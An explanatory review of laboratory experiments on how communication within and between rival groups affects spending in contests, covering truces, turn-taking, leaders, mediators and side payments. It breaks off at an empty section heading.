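Groups whose members decided individually earned more than groups that voted, whichever type of rival they faced, yet 82 of the 118 groups chose a method other than individual decisions. The earnings comparison is rough, because only three pairs consisted of two groups with individual decisions and because the groups had chosen their own methods. Neither the method students had used in the first part nor what they had earned affected their votes. When Kölle asked 91 other people to rank the methods and give reasons, 60% mentioned fairness or equality, 57% mentioned control over their own spending, and only 20% mentioned strategy or money.

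Whether a mutual ban on chats would make people better off depends on why they want to chat. A ban would leave each group with an even chance of winning and no gap in earnings, so people who care about winning or beating the rival would lose nothing and save the extra spending. But people who enjoy the conversation or the feeling of belonging to a team would lose something that the payoffs don't include.

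### What a mutual ban would need

The votes don't show that groups would reject a ban on both groups' chats. Each group could decide only about its own chat, and voting yes was reasonable because its rival would probably vote yes too. Cason and colleagues never offered a choice between chats for both groups and chats for neither. Under the assigned payoffs, a ban on both would be worth about 9 francs (30 cents) per person per period. To agree on one, groups would need a way to communicate with each other or an organiser who put the same question to both.

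Groups would also need to know whether the other side was complying. In the laboratory this was easy, because the computer controlled the chats and the decision screen showed which groups had one. Without that information, a group would have to judge by its rival's spending, which is a poor guide. Groups that talked secretly would probably spend more, but without any talk every level from 0 to 15 francs is an equilibrium, so a rival that spends 14 could have reached that level with or without a secret chat.

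Groups may keep talking privately even when outsiders can see them doing so. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2018), in *Talking Behind Your Back*, studied teams of three that invested in a joint project, after which each member divided a third of the proceeds between the other two. Two members, the partners, stayed together, while the third changed every round. When the partners could chat privately, the third member saw a row of hash signs as long as each message, and so knew that they were talking but not what they said. About half the time, the partners gave the third member nothing. The partners' expected earnings were no higher than under full cooperation, because a third member who expects nothing invests nothing. When the researchers added a public chat that all three could read, the partners used it about 90% of the time, but they still used the private one more than 60% of the time. However,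 they had never promised to stop chatting privately, and no rule punished them for it. Dividing a team's own proceeds also differs from competing with another group for a prize.

A ban would therefore probably need either control over the channels themselves or a penalty. Based on the measured averages, a group that broke the ban alone would gain about 4 francs per member in each period, so a penalty slightly above that would be enough if the organiser always caught violations. If the organiser caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Members who valued winning enough to want a chat even when the rival had one would gain the equivalent of about 6 francs from breaking the ban. The rival could also punish a violation by opening its own chat, if it could do so quickly. In the experiment it would have had to wait up to ten periods, and after the second vote it could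 not respond at all.

Cason and colleagues propose testing a small charge for the chat, which an organiser could impose without agreement between the groups. They note that in coordination games without a rival, people buy too little communication even when it costs much less than it would earn them. In a contest, the same reluctance to pay for chat could reduce wasteful spending.

If chats were banned or charged for, groups could still coordinate in other ways. Kölle's groups raised their spending by more than half without exchanging messages, because a binding vote let them act together. A ban that still allowed such votes, or allowed one member to decide for everyone, might reduce spending very little.

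A ban on private chat is not always worthwhile. *Effect of communication in heterogeneous group contests* reports an experiment in which competing groups had different costs of effort or different values for the prize. Private chat raised effort when the groups knew each other's costs and values. When they did not, it lowered effort, particularly in the groups with the advantage, so a ban would have increased the waste.

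## How does talk between rivals cut spending?

Two groups would need a way to talk to each other before they could agree to give up their private chats. In a 2012 paper, Cason and colleagues ran another version of the weakest-link contest in which the rival groups could talk to each other. Competition was less destructive than when nobody could talk, and people earned more. But people spent only 11.18 francs a period without talk, so even a perfect truce could add no more than that to their earnings, or about 37 cents. Private talk within both groups had cost them nearly 9 francs.

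Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, found the same split under the sum rule, in groups that met for a limited number of rounds. Spending rose significantly above the no-talk level when people could talk only to their own group. It fell significantly below that level when everyone could talk within and across groups, because the groups took turns winning instead of fighting. Teammates could still talk to one another in that case, so the effect of within-group talk on spending depends on whether rivals can take part in the agreement.

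| Experiment | Who could talk | Compared with no talk |
|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues (weakest-link rule) | Each group among its own members | Spending rose from 11.18 to 20.13 francs a person |
| Cason and colleagues (weakest-link rule) | Rival groups with each other | Spending fell and earnings rose |
| Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (sum rule) | Each group among its own members | Spending rose |
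| Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (sum rule) | Everyone, within and across groups | Spending fell and groups took turns winning |

A 1992 experiment by the psychologist Gary Bornstein had similar results. According to Sheremeta's review of group contests, talk within a group made its members cooperate more, while talk between the groups eased the conflict. Participants could contribute only everything or nothing, and the stronger group always won, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the lottery rule or on being able to choose exactly how much to spend.

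In all three contests the messages were non-binding, so no one could enforce a truce. How well a truce can hold depends on how many people it takes to break it.

### A truce that no single person can break

The two weakest-link groups that had settled at 8 francs a person had an expected gain of 22 francs per member. If everyone in both groups spent nothing, a fair draw would decide the winner and each person would expect to gain 30. But neither group would benefit from cutting its spending alone. If one group dropped to 4 francs a person while its rival stayed at 8, it would win only a third of the time and its members would expect to gain 16. If it dropped to zero, it would lose for certain. Both groups have to cut their spending together, and for that they need to talk to each other, just as teammates need to talk to raise their spending together.

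Once everyone spends nothing, no one gains by spending alone. If one member spends 1 franc while their teammates spend nothing, the group's strength stays at zero, so the draw is still even and the member expects 29 francs instead of 30. The contest has many equilibria, and Cason and colleagues point out that this one is the best for the six people together. The groups only have to agree on which equilibrium to play, and cheap talk is well suited to that.

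A group that can confer in private can easily break a truce in which neither group spends anything. If its three members agree to spend 1 franc each, they win for certain and gain 59 francs each instead of 30, and the members of the other group get nothing. A truce at a higher level of spending is less tempting to break. If both groups agreed on 5 francs a person, each member would expect 25, and members of a group that secretly raised its spending to about 12 francs a person, its best reply, would expect just over 30 each. But under this truce each person wastes 5 francs in every period.

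Repeated play also discourages groups from breaking a truce. In Cason and colleagues' experiment, each group saw the other's lowest effort after every period, so it would notice a broken truce at once. The group that broke it would gain 29 francs a person in that period. If both groups' earnings then fell to the level without talk, its members would each lose about 11 francs in every later period, or about 20 if earnings fell to the level with private chats. Breaking the truce would therefore pay only in the last two or three periods.

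The effect of talk also depends on why groups compete. In Bornstein and Gilula's *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, two groups of three talked privately, met the other group, and then talked privately again before each person decided whether to contribute to the fight. In one of the games, the only reason to compete was fear that the other group would. Every group that played it reached the outcome that was best for everyone, even though the last private conversation gave each group a chance to plan a surprise. In the weakest-link contest, the 59 francs are also a reason to attack a rival that one fully trusts, so a private conversation after the truce is riskier there.

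### A truce that anyone can break

Under the sum rule, one person can break a truce. In Heine and Riedl's contest, someone who buys a ticket when nobody else does earns 599 tokens instead of 360. A truce therefore has to depend on future rounds, people's reputations, or their willingness to keep promises even when breaking them would earn more.

Future rounds can be enough to deter cheating if there are several of them. If everyone goes back to spending the equilibrium amount after a breach, each earns 330 tokens a round, 30 less than under the truce. The cheat gained 239 tokens from the breach, so it takes eight rounds to cancel the gain. But people in these contests usually spend about three times the equilibrium, which leaves them with about 270 tokens a round. The cheat then loses 90 tokens a round, which cancels the gain in three rounds. Overspending therefore makes people more careful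 about breaking the truce.

This works only if people believe that the others will keep the truce. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports experiments suggesting that talk reduces doubt about the other player without removing it. People who could talk cooperated more, and their stated beliefs showed less doubt. But they still responded to the "sucker's payoff", the payoff for cooperating with someone who cheats. In Heine and Riedl's contest, a person who buys no tickets and is cheated earns only 120 tokens instead of an expected 360.

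The number of people also makes a truce harder to keep. If each of the eight independently had a 5% chance of cheating in each round, somebody would cheat in about a third of all rounds. Under the weakest-link rule, a group of three with the same 5% chance each would break the truce in about one round in 8,000, because all three would have to cheat at once. A private chat removes most of this protection because the members no longer decide independently. Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's groups lowered their spending under the sum rule, where a truce is harder to keep.

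### Taking turns

Heine and Riedl's groups took turns winning. In the first round, one member of group A buys a single ticket, and nobody else buys any. Group A wins for certain, and its members earn 600 tokens each, except for the buyer, who earns 599. Group B's members keep their 120. In the next round the groups swap roles. Each person earns about 720 tokens over the two rounds, or 360 per round, which is what they would earn on average if nobody bought tickets and a fair draw decided both rounds.

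Turn-taking gives members of the group whose turn it is to lose a stronger incentive to cheat than a truce in which nobody spends. If one of them buys 21 tickets against the winners' one, their group wins 21 times out of 22, and the cheat expects about 557 tokens instead of 120. The gain is 437 tokens, compared with 239 from breaking the truce. The cheat's three teammates gain even more, since they pay nothing. The winning group could protect its turn by buying more tickets. If its members bought 10 each, the largest gain from cheating would fall to about 243 tokens, but each of them would spend 10 tokens in every round they won.

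When groups take turns winning, the losers are the most tempted to cheat, but they hold back because their own turn comes next. Cheating gains a player 437 tokens, but if it sets off the usual fighting, the cheat earns 270 tokens in the following round instead of 600, a loss of 330. In the round after that, the cheat earns 150 tokens more than under turn-taking, which would have given them only 120. If three rounds remain after the breach, of which the cheat's group would have won two, the total loss is 510 tokens, more than the gain from cheating. If players had instead earned the same average of 360 tokens in every round, the cheat would have lost only 270 over those three rounds.

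Turn-taking has other advantages that don't appear in the average earnings. Only the four people on the side due to lose have a reason to cheat, whereas all eight do under an all-zero truce. Cheating is also easier to spot. When nobody is supposed to spend and a draw decides the winner, a group that secretly buys tickets and wins may just look lucky. Under turn-taking, as long as the side due to win has bought its ticket, a win by the other side means that somebody cheated, even if the rivals can't see each other's spending. That would matter in lobbying, where rivals often see the decision but not how much effort went into it.

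Fairness and a liking for alternation may also draw people to turn-taking. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, mention experiments in which sellers competing on price sometimes took turns even though the game gave them no incentive to do so. They suggest that some people enjoy the cooperation itself. People can also arrive at turn-taking with little discussion. In another experiment they cite, two players had to decide who would get the better outcome, and they took turns in 93% of observations. Biologists have also proposed turn-taking for animals that compete over food or mates. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* traces the idea to a study by Crowley based on the hawk-dove game, in which each animal either fights or gives way.

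Communication is probably more necessary for rival groups than for two individual rivals. Everyone in the losing group has to know that it is their turn to lose, and one member of the winning group has to buy the ticket. If all four members leave it to someone else, the winner is drawn at random, so half the time the wrong group wins and may appear to have cheated.

### The last round

Turn-taking relies on repayment in a later round, so a known last round can undermine it. Heine and Riedl's contest lasts 15 rounds. In round 15, the group due to lose has no later turn to protect, and one self-interested member is enough to buy 21 tickets. If the other group foresees this, its members have no reason to give way in round 14, because they no longer expect to win round 15 in return. The same reasoning applies to round 13, and so on back to the first round. If everyone were purely self-interested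 and knew that everyone else was, no truce would start.

Yet truces do start. Sibly and colleagues explain this by assuming that the population contains three kinds of people. Cooperative people get satisfaction from taking turns and will give way even in the last round. Competitive people hate to earn less than the other player and never give way. Self-seeking people care only about their own money. A self-seeking person who thinks the other player may be cooperative does best by imitating a cooperative player for most of the game and cheating at the end.

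Suppose two rivals have agreed to take turns winning, two rounds remain, and it is your turn to lose. If you give way, you earn 120 tokens now and 600 in the last round if the other side keeps its word. If it doesn't, you fight in the last round. If you refuse to give way, you fight in both rounds. When a fight pays 330 tokens, the equilibrium amount, giving way is worthwhile only if you are at least 78% sure that the other side will keep its word. When a fight pays 270, 45% is enough. So rivals who expect a costlier fight can take turns with less trust.

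Those figures are for one opponent, but under the sum rule all four members of a rival group must keep their word, since one member who buys tickets can spoil the last round. If their decisions are independent, 78% confidence in the group requires about 94% confidence in each member, and 45% requires about 82%. A group is therefore less reliable than an individual who is as honest as its average member, unless its members can hold one another to the promise.

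Sibly and colleagues had pairs of individuals play games for a fixed and known number of rounds, with and without cheap talk. Players chose between holding out and giving way. In some of the games, holding out always paid more in any single round, so standard theory predicts no turn-taking, but turn-taking appeared in every version. The behaviour of a large majority of players fitted one of three types (cooperative, competitive or self-seeking). In the games where holding out always paid more, talk made people more cooperative and eliminated competitive play, but it had at most a small effect on self-seeking.

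Wanting to come out ahead is one likely cause of overspending, and in these games talking to the opponent stopped people from acting on it. Talking had little effect on people who cooperate only while it benefits them, and they can still be expected to cheat at the end. Because these games were between individuals, they don't show how the two types would behave when mixed in a group. Under the sum rule, a group of cooperative people with one self-seeker may behave in the last round much like a group of self-seekers.

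A contest without a known last round helps avoid this problem, since there is always some chance of another turn. Where the end is fixed, groups could agree to stop alternating before it and leave the final rounds to a draw, which lowers the gain from cheating from 437 tokens to 239. Neither remedy fully solves the problem. Still, Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's groups avoided conflict by taking turns even though their contest had a limited number of rounds.

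### Other ways to divide the prize

Rivals could also settle without taking turns. They could agree to spend the same small amount and let the lottery pick the winner. They could toss a coin before each round and let the winner take the prize unopposed. Or one group could pay the other to stay out. The table compares these settlements in Heine and Riedl's contest, assuming that a broken agreement returns everyone to the usual overspending and 270 tokens a round. The last column shows how many later rounds of agreement a cheater must stand to lose for cheating to be unprofitable.

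| Arrangement | Average earnings per person per round | Most a person can gain by cheating once | Later rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends, and a fair draw decides | 360 | 239 | 3 |
| Everyone spends 5 tokens | 355 | 84 | 1 |
| Groups take turns | 360 | 437 | 3 if the cheat's group would win the last round, otherwise 6 |
| A coin toss picks the winner each round | 360 | 437 | 5 |
| Winners pay losers 240 each, in advance | 360 | 437 | 5 |
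| Winners pay losers 240 each, afterwards | 360 | 240 | 3 |

Equal low spending looks like the sturdiest agreement. Each member spends 5 tokens a round, which cuts the gain from cheating by about two thirds compared with an all-zero truce, because a cheat has to compete against 20 tickets instead of none. It also protects the honest side, whose members would still expect 213 tokens if someone cheated them, compared with 120 under the truce. If people respond to the payoff from being cheated as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this should make them more willing to trust the agreement. Its weakness is that small breaches are hard to notice and easy to excuse. A member who buys six tickets instead of five gains about 5 tokens, and if everyone does that every round, spending creeps back up. When groups take turns winning, the group due to lose buys nothing, so even a single ticket is a clear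 breach. That may be one reason why real groups prefer turns, although nobody seems to have tested the two arrangements against each other.

A coin toss decides who wins without anyone having to remember whose turn it is, so it also suits rivals who meet only once. But it rewards losers more slowly than turn-taking, because they have only an even chance of winning the next toss, whereas under turn-taking they would get the next round. Under the sum rule, a single member of the losing group can also overturn the result by buying tickets. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can do so alone, and the toss determines which equilibrium both groups play.

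A much stronger side may reject an even toss. In Zhang's contest between groups of three and five, the large group earned 17.88 tokens a period when both groups could talk privately, and the small group earned 3.36. If they had spent nothing and tossed a fair coin, the large group would have expected 14 tokens and the small one 12, so the large group earned more by fighting. Both groups would have done better with no spending and a weighted draw that gave the large group a chance of winning between about 72% and 98%. But rivals who disagree about how strong they are may find it hard to agree on the weights.

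An advantage of **side payments** is that they need no second contest. In Heine and Riedl's game, a group that stays out earns 120 tokens a person and could earn 270 by fighting, so its members need at least 150 each to stay out. Members of the unopposed group earn 600 each, so they can pay up to 330 each and still do as well as they would by fighting. Any payment between 150 and 330 leaves everyone better off. The 180-token difference is the combined amount that one person on each side would waste by fighting. But without enforcement, somebody always has a reason to cheat, because a group paid in advance can buy tickets anyway, and a group that has promised to pay afterwards can keep the money.

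Groups face two further problems that individuals don't. The four winners have to raise 960 tokens between them, and each is again tempted to free-ride by leaving the other three to pay. Some prizes also can't be passed on. For example, a town that wins a road budget may not be allowed to give its neighbour a share. Turn-taking needs no transfer of money, because the side that gives up one prize gets the next.

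The evidence for these alternatives comes almost entirely from contests between individuals. Sheremeta's 2015 review lists side payments, which Kimbrough and Sheremeta tested in 2013, and a shared coordination device, which they tested with Shields in 2014, among the methods that worked when one person faced another. Of the methods on that list, only talk between rivals had also been tried between groups by then. According to *Revenge or collusion?*, a more recent experiment on contests between teams, researchers still rarely study ways of settling group contests.

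Results from contests between individuals may carry over reasonably well to groups under the weakest-link rule if members can't confer in private, since no single member can undo what the groups agree. They are a weaker guide to the sum rule, where any one of the eight people in two groups of four can break a settlement.

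## When does talk between rivals fail?

In Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's contest, everyone could take part in the settlement. Real groups more often send a leader to negotiate, and leaders don't always cut spending. In a working paper that the *European Economic Review* published in 2026, Heine and Riedl tested five versions of their sum-rule contest on 360 people, with nine pairs of groups in each version.

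One version had no leaders. In the other four, one randomly chosen member of each group moved first in every round, and the other three saw how many tickets this leader had bought before they bought their own. In two of these versions, the winning group split the prize equally. In the other two, the winning group's leader received all 1,920 tokens and could divide them in any way. For each way of dividing the prize, the rival leaders could chat privately for 45 seconds before every round in one version but not in the other.

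Heine and Riedl compared the versions by ranking all 45 pairs of groups from the lowest spending (1) to the highest (45). Their test statistics imply these average ranks:

| Version | Leaders can't chat | Leaders can chat |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 18.6 | – |
| Leader moves first, equal shares | 27.0 | 12.2 |
| Leader moves first and divides the prize | 29.6 | 27.7 |

When the prize was shared equally, pairs whose leaders could chat ranked much lower in spending than pairs whose leaders could not. When leaders divided the prize, chat made almost no difference. Spending in the two versions with chat already differed in the first round, and the gap widened as spending fell over time with equal shares and tended to rise when leaders divided the prize.

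Even where chat reduced spending, it mainly cancelled out the extra spending that leaders tended to cause. Groups whose leaders chatted and shared equally did not spend significantly less than groups without leaders. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the p-values Heine and Riedl report for the comparisons with the other three versions that had leaders, between 0.026 and 0.032, appear to come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would put them just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

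### What the leaders said

A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the leaders' messages by topic. When leaders discussed spending 40 tokens or less per person, they spent about 14 tokens less under equal shares and 21 less when they controlled the prize. When they discussed spending more than 80, they spent 19 more under equal shares and 13 more when they controlled the prize. Under equal shares, leaders also spent about 10 tokens more when they made small talk or tried to bond. Perhaps friendly chat replaced bargaining, or leaders who had given up on a deal chatted about other things. Heine and Riedl call this analysis exploratory.

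They did not measure how often leaders kept their word. The drop of 14 tokens suggests that talk of low spending was at least partly sincere, but a leader who went from the usual 90 tokens or so to a full truce would have cut far more. Many of the agreements were probably modest. If all four members of a group spent 40 tokens each, the group's total of 160 would still be above the equilibrium.

The followers never learned what the leaders had said. A leader could pass on an agreement only by buying few tickets and hoping the others would do the same. In the version with chat and equal shares, each follower spent about 0.4 tokens less for every token the leader cut. If that relationship is causal, a leader who dropped from 90 tokens to zero would bring three followers who also spent 90 down to about 54 each, and the group would still spend about 162 tokens.

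Taking turns is even harder to arrange when only the leaders talk, because the other three members of the losing group don't know that it is their turn to lose. When leaders discussed alternating, their spending did not change significantly.

Heine and Riedl suggest adding communication between leaders and followers. This might solve the problem, because followers who hear the agreement can act on it. But a private channel inside each group could raise spending, as it did in the experiments where only teammates could talk. A meeting that both groups attend seems safer, since everyone hears the same agreement.

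### Why control of the prize undid the effect

Leaders who chose how to divide the prize talked about low spending less often than leaders bound to equal shares, though such talk was associated with at least as large a drop in spending. The leaders who divided the prize had more to gain from fighting. Under equal shares, a leader gains 239 tokens by breaking an all-zero truce with a single ticket. A leader who keeps the whole prize would gain 959, earning 2,039 tokens instead of an expected 1,080. Most leaders did not keep everything, and about 60% of the amounts they gave to followers were close to an equal share, but breaking a truce was still worth at least as much to them as to a leader bound to equal shares.

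Leaders also rewarded followers for spending. They seldom gave anyone more than an equal share, but they often gave less to followers who had spent less than the leader. In the version with chat, a follower who spent one more token received about 1.26 more tokens of prize money if the group won. With an even chance of winning, that returns 0.63 tokens on average, so a one-token ticket has a net cost of about 0.37 tokens. At that price, self-interested followers would buy tickets until the group had spent about 320 tokens rather than 120. The estimate of 1.26 is imprecise, but an apparently fair rule like this can remove most of the restraint that free-riding puts on spending.

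When leaders could chat and divide the prize, a leader tended to spend about 12 tokens more for every 100 that the rival group had spent in the previous round. In the other versions with leaders, the rival's past spending had no clear effect on the leader's spending.

The remedy here is to change the incentives. Heine and Riedl's comparison supports this, because spending was much lower with the same 45-second chat when a rule fixed equal shares. The leaders could also have agreed to stop rewarding high spending. In periods when they discussed giving followers little, they spent about 16 tokens less, and when they discussed giving them a lot, they spent about 12 more. But neither leader could have checked whether the other was keeping such an agreement, because the rival group never saw how a leader divided the prize.

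### Advisers who want peace

A leader who wants less spending still has to persuade the group. Eisenkopf (2013), in *The Impact of Management Incentives in Intergroup Contests*, studied how a manager's pay affects this persuasion. Two groups of two competed for ten rounds under the sum rule. Each member had 1,000 points per round and received another 1,000 if the group won, which gives an equilibrium of 125 points per member. A group's manager could not spend points or talk to the other group. The manager sent a message to both members, chatted with each separately and then recommended an amount to spend.

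Some managers earned a fixed sum. Others competed with the rival manager for a bonus, and their chance of winning it rose either with their own group's share of total spending or with the rival group's share. Managers rewarded for the rival group's share therefore gained when their own group spent less.

| Manager's pay | Average recommendation | Average spending per member | Change in spending when the recommendation rises by 100 |
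|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards high spending | 438 | 385 | 69 |
| Fixed | 331 | 311 | 90 |
| Rewards low spending | 281 | 252 | 55 |
| No manager | – | 299 | – |

Members followed the manager's advice quite closely, although it was not binding. They did so less when the manager's pay depended on their spending, especially if the recommendation was very high or very low. Only the difference between the two kinds of incentive pay is clearly significant. Groups whose manager gained from low spending did not spend significantly less than groups without a manager, and they still spent twice the equilibrium.

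Eisenkopf concludes that restraining a group is harder than rousing it, and points to loyalty among members and distrust of a manager with a personal stake. Another reason is the structure of the contest. Two members who act as one count both prizes, so if the rival group spends 500 points, they should also spend 500, or 250 each. Members of groups with a peace-minded manager spent 252 each. A manager who talked them down further, while the rivals kept spending 250 each, would have cost the members money. Paying managers to seek peace is therefore not enough unless they can also make a deal with each other, and Eisenkopf's experiment gave them no channel for that.

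### Friendly words without a proposal

Bhaumik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Identity, Communication, and Conflict*, studied a channel that let rivals communicate almost nothing. They recruited 316 British and immigrant students at the University of Nottingham for two-person lottery contests. In each of 20 rounds, a participant faced a randomly chosen opponent, received 200 pence and bid for a prize of 200 pence. In equilibrium, each would bid 50 pence.

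In some sessions, participants saw whether their opponent was British or an immigrant, along with the opponent's age and season of birth. In some sessions, they could send one of three ready-made self-descriptions, such as that they valued family or treated everyone as equals, or send nothing. The researchers ruled out free chat, which lets rivals agree on a strategy, because they wanted to know whether contact reduces conflict even when no agreement is possible.

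| What participants had | Average bid, in pence | Change from rounds 1–10 to rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.8 | −17.4 |
| Messages only | 81.1 | −5.9 |
| Opponent's background only | 76.7 | −9.9 |
| Both | 82.0 | −14.2 |

Neither the messages nor the information about background had a significant effect on the average bid. People also bid about the same against opponents of their own immigration status as against others. Bhaumik and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which drawing attention to race or religion increased conflict. They suggest that immigration status, which people acquire, may matter less than an identity they are born with. They also note that their participants learned nothing about an opponent's race, which may have kept hostility low.

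People learned to bid less in all four versions, but among those who knew nothing about their opponents, the fall in bids was 11.6 pence smaller when they could send messages. Opponents changed every round, so everyone in a session could influence everyone else. The results therefore rest on few independent observations, and this pattern needs to be replicated.

The messages people received made no clear difference to their bids. Unexpectedly, people bid about 5 pence more in rounds when they sent the message about family or friendship. A kind self-description gives the receiver no information about what the sender will bid. It resembles the small talk between the leaders in Heine and Riedl's study, which was also associated with higher spending.

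Rivals therefore seem to need a way to make proposals, such as "we both spend nothing" or "you win this time and I win next time", and they may also need to meet again. In this experiment, even a clear promise would have been hard to rely on, because a participant who broke it would probably face someone else in the next round. Bhaumik and colleagues' experiment differed from the successful ones in both respects, so its results can't show which matters more.

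### Fear and greed

When rivals can talk freely and their followers hear every word, whether a promise of peace holds depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. In the game of fear that Bornstein and Gilula studied, a group that expects peace does best by keeping it, and every group made peace after meeting its rival.

Bornstein and Gilula also tested a game of greed, a version of Chicken in which a group that expects the other to stay peaceful does best by attacking. The discussions followed the same order, but on average 78% of the six players joined the fight. They conclude that talk between groups is very effective against fear and practically useless against greed.

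*The Effects of Within-Group Communication on Group Decision and Individual Choice* (Bornstein, Mingelgrin and Rutte, 1996) reports an earlier experiment that used the same two kinds of game but allowed talk only within each team. The vast majority of teams chose to compete in both games. Talk with the other side therefore seems to have brought complete peace in the game of fear, while most people still competed in the game of greed. The size of the change is uncertain because the comparison is between separate experiments. The comparison also doesn't show how the game of greed would have gone without the private discussion that followed the meeting between teams.

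Heine and Riedl's contest is a game of greed by this definition, because buying a ticket is profitable when nobody else buys one. The contests in which talk lowered spending are also games of greed, but the groups in them met repeatedly. Talk probably worked there because a group that cheated in one round risked losing the gains from cooperation in later rounds. Bornstein and Gilula describe one series of talks followed by a single decision, so a group that cheated had no later rounds to lose.

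Enforcement could remove the temptation to break a truce, but a longer or friendlier conversation would not. In Heine and Riedl's contest under equal shares, a fine of 240 tokens would cancel the gain from breaking a truce in which nobody spends anything, as long as an organiser caught every breach. The only remaining obstacle would be each group's fear that the other might attack anyway, which talk is good at reducing.

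### Talking after the fighting has started

Most experiments on communication let participants communicate before the first round. Outside the laboratory, rivals often start talking only after they have fought for a while, and the talks eventually end. Eisenkopf (2015), in *Communication and Conflict Management*, reproduced this with pairs of individuals who competed for 50 rounds under the lottery rule. No pair could communicate in the first ten rounds. In rounds 11 to 25, some pairs could chat for 60 seconds before each decision. They could not communicate after that.

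Pairs that spent more in the first ten rounds also spent more later. An extra 100 points of early spending was associated with about 16 more points per round while the chat was open and about 15 more in the 25 rounds after it closed. Among pairs that had made peace by the end of the chat, the increase after it closed was only about 5 points and statistically weak. These effects are small compared with the effect of chat itself, which cut spending from about 250 points a round to less than 100 in every version and to less than 35 in most. But the effects of early spending hardly faded over the rest of the experiment.

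Eisenkopf thinks this suggests that earlier fighting makes a settlement harder to reach, perhaps because people want to retaliate. Alternatively, some pairs may have contained more competitive people, who spent more before, during and after the talks. The experiment did not assign the early spending at random, so it can't separate the two explanations. Opening a channel earlier should help if resentment is the cause, but would change little if personality is.

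Eisenkopf also varied the prize. Some pairs competed for 1,000 points in every round. For others, the computer picked one of the 50 rounds at the end, and the winner of that round received a single prize of 50,000 points, worth €25. Each round was worth the same on average in both cases, so a purely self-interested player who was indifferent to risk should have behaved identically.

The table counts the pairs that had settled, meaning they spent one point or less on average over five rounds. This definition includes pairs who took turns. The last two rows add a third person, who lost a point for every four that the contestants spent and so had a reason to want peace.

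| Rounds 11–25 | Many prizes, rounds 21–25 | Many prizes, rounds 46–50 | One prize, rounds 21–25 | One prize, rounds 46–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Chat between rivals | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Chat with a mediator | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Chat with a mediator who could punish | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 13 | 6 of 13 |

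Talk settled most conflicts whether there was one prize or many, but significantly fewer when there was only one. With many prizes, rivals who take turns or spend equal amounts can expect to end up with similar earnings. With one prize, one rival leaves with €25 more than the other, whatever they agree, so people who care about equal outcomes, and not only equal chances, have less reason to settle. Where possible, dividing the prize or spreading it over several rounds would remove this obstacle.

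Some agreements also broke down after the chat closed. Of the pairs that talked and had settled by round 25, 72% were still at peace at the end when there were many prizes, and 59% when there was one. No pair that was still fighting when the chat closed made peace later. Letting pairs talk again occasionally might have repaired the broken agreements and settled some of the remaining conflicts, but Eisenkopf did not test this.

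### Mediators and punishment

In Eisenkopf's experiment, pairs with a mediator in their chat did not spend significantly more or less than pairs who talked alone, whether or not the mediator could punish them. All the mediators saw what both contestants spent. In rounds 11 to 25, some could also take points from a contestant by giving up one of their own for every five they removed.

This is partly because there was little left to improve. With many prizes, 13 of 14 pairs settled by themselves, so even a perfect mediator could have added only one more settlement. There was more room for improvement with a single prize, and mediated pairs did somewhat better, with 9 of 14 at peace at the end compared with 4 of 13 without a mediator. But two of the mediated pairs had stopped fighting before the mediator arrived, and the samples are too small for the remaining difference to mean much.

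The mediators also had no new information to offer, because the contestants already saw each other's spending after every round. In theory, a mediator is more useful when rivals are hiding something, such as how strong they are, that they might tell a third party but not each other. These mediators were also untrained participants with a stake in the outcome.

Few of them used their power to punish. Only about 10% threatened to, and punishment occurred in only four pairs, three of which never settled. Those who did punish gave poor reasons or none, so the contestants may not have understood what they were supposed to do differently. The threat of punishment also ended with the chat in round 26. The experiment is therefore a weak test of enforcement. A penalty that both sides know in advance, that follows every breach and that lasts as long as the agreement could work much better, particularly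 between groups that meet only once. Eisenkopf's pairs met 50 times and could punish each other by going back to fighting.

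## When is lower effort a loss and not a saving?

In nearly all the contests discussed so far, a truce harmed nobody, because spending only improved a side's chance of winning. When effort also produces something, as it does when a company's sales teams compete, a truce saves the rivals some work but hurts the company. Whether talk between rivals helps therefore depends on what their effort produces and who benefits from it.

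In *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*, Sutter and Strassmair (2009) controlled who could chat with whom in teams whose effort had a value of its own.

### A contest that produces something

In the main experiment, Sutter and Strassmair put 408 students into teams of three, and each team faced the same rival for ten rounds. In each round, every member chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost of the effort squared divided by 100. A team's output was the sum of its members' efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, which represented luck. The team earned 1.5 points per unit of output, split equally among its members. The team with the lower output then paid 90 points to the other, so each loser gave up 30 points and each winner gained 30.

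Effort creates points, whereas the transfer only moves them from one team to the other. If all six people choose the same effort e, each expects to earn 1.5e − e²/100.

| Everyone's effort | What leads to it | Expected earnings per person |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Self-interest, with no transfer at stake | 31.3 |
| 62.5 | Self-interest in the contest (equilibrium) | 54.7 |
| 75 | The best outcome for both teams together | 56.3 |
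| 100 | Each team acting as one | 50.0 |

These benchmarks come from comparing the cost of one more unit of effort with its return. At effort e, one more unit costs e/50 points. A self-interested member receives half a point of the 1.5 that the unit earns, so without a transfer that member would stop at 25. In the contest, when the teams are level, one more unit also raises the chance of winning by one eightieth. Winning instead of losing is worth 60 points to each member, so the unit brings another 0.75 points. The total of 1.25 points covers the cost up to an effort of 62.5.

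A team acting as one counts the gains of all three members, which total 3.75 points per unit of effort. Its best effort would be 187.5, but the maximum is 100, so it chooses 100. For the two teams combined, the transfer between them cancels out, so each unit is worth 1.5 points and the best effort is 75.

The rivalry is useful here because it raises self-interested people's effort from 25 to 62.5, which makes up for most of their free-riding and adds about 23 points to each person's expected earnings. It would become harmful if the losing team had to pay more than 120 points, because equilibrium effort would then exceed 75.

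### What each channel did

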